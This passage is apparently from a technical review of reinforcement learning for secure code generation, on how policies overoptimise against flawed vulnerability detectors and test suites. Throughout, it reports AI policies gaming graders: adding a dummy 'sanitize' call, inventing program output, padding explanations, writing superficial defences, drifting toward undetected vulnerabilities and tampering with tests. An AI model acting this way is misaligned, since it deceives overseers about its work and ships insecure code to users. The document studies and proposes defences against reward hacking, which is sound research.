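Suppose a detector accepts 80% of secure customer lookups and 20% of vulnerable ones, unless the code calls a function named `sanitize`. It accepts 95% of code with that call, whatever the function does. If 5% of both secure and vulnerable rollouts contain the call, the reward gap is 0.57, far larger than SecCoderX's. Yet even a vulnerable program with the call has a higher expected reward than a parameterised query without it. As the policy learns to add the call, the gap shrinks, falling to 0.06 when 90% of rollouts contain it.

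Egashira and colleagues tested this kind of error on long sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, building one flaw at a time into the checker. Randomly rejecting up to half of the correct answers, or accepting up to half of the wrong ones, mostly delayed learning. Accepting any answer that contained a certain word was far more harmful, and how harmful depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

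The trigger "Certainly" did limited harm because the policy just added it to the start of its usual calculation. To get "python" into its answers, the policy started writing code and inventing the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference between triggers with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would give to the rollouts containing the trigger. In the group of four customer lookups, the true advantages were +1.73 for the parameterised query and −0.58 for each of the others. If the trigger is a call to `sanitize`, its conditional advantage is +0.58 when the parameterised query and one injectable query both contain it, and −0.58 when only injectable queries do. In the experiments, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional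 advantage usually disappeared.

A checker with a lower error rate did not always produce a better policy. One flawed checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, above or below, and training levelled off. A second accepted only those on one side of the correct answer, so it made fewer errors at the start. The policies trained with it ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

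Wrongly rejecting good answers was much less harmful, even when the checker did so systematically. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. A security detector that flagged every use of `strcpy` might be similarly harmless, since a policy can copy strings in other ways. But if the detector flagged every database query, the customer lookup would provide no training signal, because the policy can't do the lookup without a query.

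A detector's error rates can also vary by type of vulnerability, which the average gap doesn't show. Suppose that half of the vulnerable rollouts contain SQL injection, which the detector flags 95% of the time, and half follow unsafe file links, which it flags 25% of the time. It also flags 30% of secure code. The overall detection rate is then 60%, and the gap is 0.30. But GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. The gap is 0.65 on the database prompts and −0.05 on the file prompts, so training would fix the injections and slowly make the file handling worse. Once the injections are gone, the detector flags 25% of the remaining vulnerable rollouts.

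### When the tests themselves let errors through

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the errors of a real grader, which differ somewhat from both coin flips and planted trigger words. The grader was the widely used set of original tests for MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. There are about three tests per task, and they accept some wrong programs. They accept the same wrong programs every time, so the errors don't average out as random flips do.

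Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks, with five random seeds and 400 steps each. Zhang rewarded one version using the original tests and the other using about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing any data. The version trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward, but after training it scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 other tasks. The 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower.

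Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and classified 48% as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In most of the other cases, the additional tests were at fault. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Training seems to have preserved these mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

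This result is encouraging for imperfect rewards, but it has limits. Both versions gained less than three points on the MBPP tasks held out from training, so better tests had little room to make a difference. The models were small and the runs were short. The original tests were also far more accurate than any security detector on PrimeVul. On the 173 training tasks where a check before training found no leaks, only 2% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests.

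### What the gap is on real rollouts

Rollouts are probably easier for a detector to tell apart than PrimeVul's pairs. SecCoderX improved safety on CyberSecEval, but the gain disappeared in the ablation without the detector's verdict. A reward equivalent to 150 perfectly graded programs is unlikely to have produced that gain, so the gap on rollouts was probably much larger than 0.01, at least for the weaknesses that CyberSecEval checks.

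How much larger is hard to infer from the outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Yan and colleagues in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those judges had a different task, comparing answers with a reference, but SecCoderX's policies improved with a reward model that is only 61% accurate on SVEN and 60% on ProSec. Either the reward model is more accurate on the rollouts than on those datasets, or accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a policy can learn from a reward.

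SecCoderX's policies may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the detector's verdicts. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Two of SecCoderX's three policies are Qwen models, but the third, CodeLlama-7B, had a similar gain on CyberSecEval, which makes this explanation less likely. A training run with the detector's verdicts randomly shuffled among the rollouts would test it directly, but Wu and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

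The more informative experiment would measure D and F on the policy's own programs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates at the start and end of training, because a grader's errors change with the code it receives. They cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger models.

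Ten rollouts for each of CWEval's 119 tasks would give 1,190 programs with verdicts from execution. If 40% were vulnerable, the margin of error on the gap would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more because answers to the same task resemble each other. That is precise enough to distinguish PrimeVul's gap of 0.01 from SVEN's 0.23. The team should also calculate the gap separately for each CWE, and for programs with and without features such as comments or validation functions, though these figures would be rough with so few tasks.

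Someone would first have to write attacks for SecCoderX's own prompts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows that execution can be affordable even on large projects. It describes an audit of 873 program repairs that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent. When run beside the correct fix, 19.4% of the repairs behaved differently on a case described in the task, and a language model reviewer classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong. The test programs cost about $46 in model calls. An audit of a few thousand SecCoderX rollouts would cost little compared with the training and could start before the first update.

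## What happens when a policy is optimised against a weak detector

An audit before training measures the detector on code from the untrained policy. Training then moves the policy towards code the detector accepts, including vulnerable code it misses. Vulnerabilities the detector can recognise become rare, so most of the remaining ones are those it misses. Its detection rate on the policy's output therefore falls, even though the detector hasn't changed.

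### Three types of program

Suppose the answers to a prompt come in three types. Half are secure, 40% contain a vulnerability that the detector flags, and 10% contain a different vulnerability that it accepts. Accepted code earns a reward of 1 and flagged code earns 0. The detector accepts all the secure answers and flags 80% of the vulnerable ones, so its reward gap is 0.80, far larger than that of SecCoderX's reward model on any benchmark. As a rough stand-in for GRPO, suppose each round of training doubles the weight of accepted code and then rescales the three shares to add up to 100%.

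| Round | Secure | Vulnerable, flagged | Vulnerable, accepted | Average reward | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 67% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.86 | 50% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 0.96 | 20% |
| 6 | 82.5% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0.99 | 6% |

Training raises the share of secure programs a good deal at first, but that share can never exceed 83.3%, because secure code and missed vulnerabilities earn the same reward and their ratio stays at five to one. By round 6, about 90% of the ten-rollout groups contain no flagged program and so provide no learning signal for GRPO.

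This stall happens because the detector misses the same type of vulnerable program every time. If its errors were random, it would have some chance of catching every vulnerable program each time the policy wrote it, and the stall would not occur.

The secure share can also fall. Suppose the missed programs are a little shorter or closer to the reference answer, and another part of the reward gives them a higher score for this, so that their weight grows by a factor of 2.5 per round instead of 2. The secure share then peaks at 67% in round 3 and drops to 56% by round 6 and 35% by round 10. The share of code that the detector accepts rises throughout and exceeds 99% by round 6.

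### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation, and the standard measurements of it come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models against learned rewards and used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to measure true quality. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

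R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the learned reward model and of its training set. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak in true quality at d = e^(α/β − 1). Quality returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, it peaks at a KL of about 7.4 and returns to its starting level at about 55.

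*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted those results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length, a well-known surface cue, did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The effect of more preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law for it.

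These studies concern general preferences, and none estimates α and β for a vulnerability detector. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect a peak in secure code training but can't predict where it will be.

### Flawed graders beside an exact one

The gold reward in those experiments was itself a learned model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task for which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A language model with four billion parameters has to name the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out which features actually decided each outcome.

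They trained the model for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of flawed grader. The exact grader scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect training. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The table shows most of the graders, with two scores where they ran two seeds. The true score started at 0.731.

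| Grader used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Checks that the real reasons appear, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the named features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
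| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The model learned to add superfluous reasons when it was trained against graders that did not penalise them. With the grader that checked only for sufficiency, the model went from naming about six features to seven or eight, often including several that had no bearing on the decision. In the first of the two runs, that grader gave the final explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667.

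Random misreadings damaged the true score about as much, so optimistic graders aren't the only harmful ones. But a team would have taken the padded explanations for a success, whereas the noisy grader reported lower scores than the model deserved. Arunkumar and colleagues also estimate that optimistic graders do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error that reaches the policy. A second implementation confirmed the direction of this difference but not its size.

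The damage from the sufficiency grader was also much smaller in the second implementation. It appeared in all ten runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiments. Five attempts to explain the difference failed.

For a detector that only accepts or flags code, the selection error between secure and vulnerable programs is (1 − reward gap)/2. SecCoderX's reward model, with a gap of 0.23 on SVEN, would have a selection error of 0.385, nearly twice that of the sufficiency grader. Ranking errors of this size are large enough to be a concern, but SecCoderX won't necessarily fail, because its gap on real rollouts is probably larger and it flags too much code rather than too little.

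### Repairing code to satisfy a grader

The most direct evidence on secure code comes from Le and colleagues, who compared graders in both training and repeated repair. In the repair experiment, GPT-5.4 mini wrote answers to CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds in response to one of four security signals. These were FALCON's executed attacks, the static analyser CodeQL, an LLM judge that read the source code, and an attacker model that wrote complete security tests, including the expected results. None of the four was a trained detector, and none had access to CWEval's own tests, which measured the true result.

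| Signal | Rise in programs the signal called secure | Change in func-sec@1 on hidden tests | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points | +30 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points | +8 |
| LLM judge | +16.0 points | 0.0 points | 0 |
| Attacker's own tests | +11.8 points | −1.7 points | −2 |

Training with the LLM judge as the reward raised the judge's own score three times as much as training with CodeQL raised CodeQL's, but the number of programs that both worked and resisted attack did not change. Although CodeQL was a poor detector in the same paper's accuracy comparison, the modest gain it measured was real. A larger rise in a signal's own score is therefore no reason to prefer that signal.

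The judge's feedback produced no net change in solved tasks, but the results varied by language. The published percentages correspond to six more solved tasks in Python, four fewer in C++, two fewer in Go, and no change in C or JavaScript. The feedback was therefore useful in Python, but in C++ and Go it led the model to break working programs. These differences could partly be luck, since there were few tasks per language and only one run per signal. Even so, a team that tested only on Python would have wrongly concluded that the judge's feedback helped overall.

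### Training on a learned score

In the reinforcement learning experiment, Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B with GRPO on 655 tasks. Half of each rollout's reward came from its unit tests and half from a security score. The three security scores were REAL, an earlier reward based on static analysis; SecCodePRM, the learned process reward model; and FALCON. They also tried the average of each pair, for six rewards in all, and trained three times with each. None of the rewards came from an LLM judge.

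Each run made 50 passes over the training tasks with eight rollouts per prompt, generating about 262,000 programs. The table gives func-sec@1 on 164 held-out tasks, graded by the benchmark's own functional and security tests. The paper doesn't label which FALCON combination got which score, so the last two rows are based on the assumption that the scores are listed in the same order as the rewards.

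| Security score in the reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every policy steadily raised its training reward, but with the 3B model, held-out performance eventually declined under REAL and SecCodePRM while their rewards kept rising. This is the overoptimisation curve in secure code generation, with a learned security model as one of the rewards. Le and colleagues plot the decline but don't state its size. At 7B, the decline was less clear, and the learned and static rewards mainly helped less than FALCON did.

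This result supports only limited conclusions. Func-sec@1 combines function and security, so the decline could reflect broken programs as well as vulnerable ones. Le and colleagues don't report SecCodePRM's detection or false alarm rate on the rollouts, so it is unclear whether it was inaccurate from the start or became so as the policy changed. The final test runs code, as FALCON does, so it can't measure whether a learned score helps prevent weaknesses that have no observable effect at run time. The team was also testing its own system against competitors.

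SecCodePRM's score was still useful alongside FALCON's, and if the scores are in the assumed order, adding it raised the 7B result by 8.6 points.

SecCoderX's policies improved on CyberSecEval after training on a learned detector, which seems to conflict with the decline at 3B. Both studies trained for very roughly 500 steps, but SecCoderX used each of its 24,000 prompts five times, while Le and colleagues used each of theirs 50 times. More repetition gives a policy many more chances to find what the grader accepts on a particular task. SecCoderX also rewards staying close to the original answer. Wu and colleagues report only the finished policies, so we can't tell from their results whether security peaked earlier.

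### How the policy's code might change

The most obvious danger is that the policy deletes functionality, which SecCoderX's length term is meant to prevent. This danger is inferred, because Wu and colleagues included the term from the start and report no policy that learned to write empty programs. Cheng and colleagues did observe a very similar failure in mathematics, where a policy trained only on step scores came to give empty or irrelevant replies.

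A policy can also delete security features when the reward comes from functional tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found a patch in a coding agent's training data that removed a login service's checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. The patch passed its tests, so it became an example for the agent to imitate. However, the agent that wrote the patch had not been trained against a vulnerability detector.

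Superficial defences, additions that look like protection such as a check that doesn't cover the dangerous case, are harder to recognise. They could explain the LLM judge's results under repair, but Le and colleagues did not classify the edits, so this is an inference. The closest observed parallel is in the access-rule experiments, where the model added padding that the grader couldn't identify as worthless.

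A policy may also drift towards weaknesses that the detector doesn't detect. In the three-type example, programs with such weaknesses grow from 10% to over 16% of all code without any change in how they are written. No study has yet tracked weakness types during training against a fixed vulnerability detector, so this drift is also an inference. Pahwa and colleagues' attacking model got better at evading the original reviewer, but they rewarded it for evasion.

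### Which results rest on an independent check

A rising training reward can accompany any of these outcomes, as well as real progress. Distinguishing them requires a security test that was not used in training and doesn't make the same mistakes as the reward. Systems for writing secure code differ in how far their results meet this standard.

| System | Source of the security signal | Check on the result | Independent? |
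|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON repair | Executed attacks | CWEval's hidden tests | Yes |
| Le and colleagues' trained policies | Static, learned and executed rewards | Held-out functional and security tests | Yes |
| SecCoderX | Trained detector | CWEval's tests | Yes |
| SecCoderX | Trained detector | CyberSecEval's static analyser | Partly |
| Quan and colleagues' token rewards | LLM judge and reward model | CWEval's tests | Yes |
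| SecCodePRM, ranking only | Process reward model | CWEval's tests | Yes |
| SecCodePRM, ranking only | Process reward model | CodeQL on SVEN | Doubtful, since static analysers helped label its training data |
| BRACE | Advice from a language model | CWEval's tests | Yes |
| GoodVibe | A language model's own security knowledge | A fine-tuned judge | Doubtful, since a repeat with a similar judge gave very different scores |

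A detector and a benchmark's analyser can make the same errors even if they have different origins. For example, SecCoderX's detector and CyberSecEval's analyser may both rate code as safer when it uses a string function that takes a size limit, even if the code could never overflow. Both would then record an improvement, although an attack would have the same result with or without the limit. This may help explain why SecCoderX's gains are more consistent on CyberSecEval than on CWEval.

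A second language model is also a limited check on the first. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether models can recognise coding sessions in which an agent had gamed its task, for example by altering tests. GPT-5.2, the best model, had an average F1 of 45% when it read each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. It was worse at detecting tricks that depended on what the code meant than those visible in its form. A judge trying to spot superficial defences would face much the same difficulty, although the benchmark isn't about vulnerabilities.

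### How well the remedies work

A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. All of Le and colleagues' runs used this penalty with a small coefficient (0.001), but it did not prevent the decline at 3B. The policies trained with FALCON stayed closer to the original model than the others, though this may be a result of the better reward rather than a cause of the better performance. A stronger penalty might delay overoptimisation, but it would also hold back real improvements, and nobody has tested this trade-off for secure code.

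Early stopping would preserve the policy at its most secure, if the team could identify that point. In the example where security fell, it peaked in the third round, when the detector accepted 93% of the code and its acceptance rate was still rising. The reward doesn't show when to stop, so the team needs to run an independent check at intervals. After using that check to choose a version of the policy, the team should use a different set of tests for the final score.

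Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM produced slightly lower scores than REAL alone at both model sizes, while averaging either with FALCON produced large gains. Le and colleagues mention earlier work in which cautious use of several reward models reduced overoptimisation. Averaging is not especially cautious, because a high score from one grader can offset a low score from the other. Accepting a program only when both graders accept it would be a fairer test of the cautious approach, though it would also reject any program that either grader wrongly flagged.

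Retraining the detector on fresh rollouts tackles the cause directly by giving it examples of what it has started to miss. Pahwa and colleagues' results support this, since their reviewer improved more against an attacker that kept adapting than against a fixed one. But the labels for the fresh rollouts can't come from the old detector, because it would label the vulnerabilities it misses as secure.

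A detector may not need retraining if it is good enough. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a learned detector of test tampering as a penalty in GRPO. The detector stayed accurate as the policy changed, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. It reads the policy's internal states and ranked cheating above honest work on the same problem almost perfectly. No vulnerability detector has come close to that accuracy on realistic code.

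Arunkumar and colleagues recommend auditing a grader before training. They tested each grader on explanations written to cover the whole range of quality, including heavily padded ones that the untrained model rarely produced. Similarly, an audit of a vulnerability detector that used only the untrained policy's programs could miss the errors that matter later in training, so it should also include empty programs, programs with features removed and programs with ineffective checks.

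Executing a sample of the rollouts is probably the most practical remedy for a large set of prompts. In the original three-type example, suppose a team runs attacks on a random 10% of accepted programs and sets the reward to 0 whenever an attack succeeds. If the attacks find every vulnerability, the missed type gets an average reward of 0.9 and secure code gets 1. When weights grow each round in proportion to 2 raised to the reward, the ratio of missed vulnerabilities to secure programs halves every ten rounds instead of staying constant. If the attacks find only half of the vulnerabilities, halving the ratio takes 20 rounds.

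The sample would have to be larger where the rest of the reward favours the missed type. In the example with a growth factor of 2.5, the team would need to test about a third of accepted programs just to stop the missed type from growing relative to secure code. Cheng and colleagues' training in mathematics stayed stable when they checked a tenth of the problems, but nobody has reported the equivalent experiment for security. Le and colleagues applied FALCON's probes throughout training, so their results don't show how much execution a learned reward needs.
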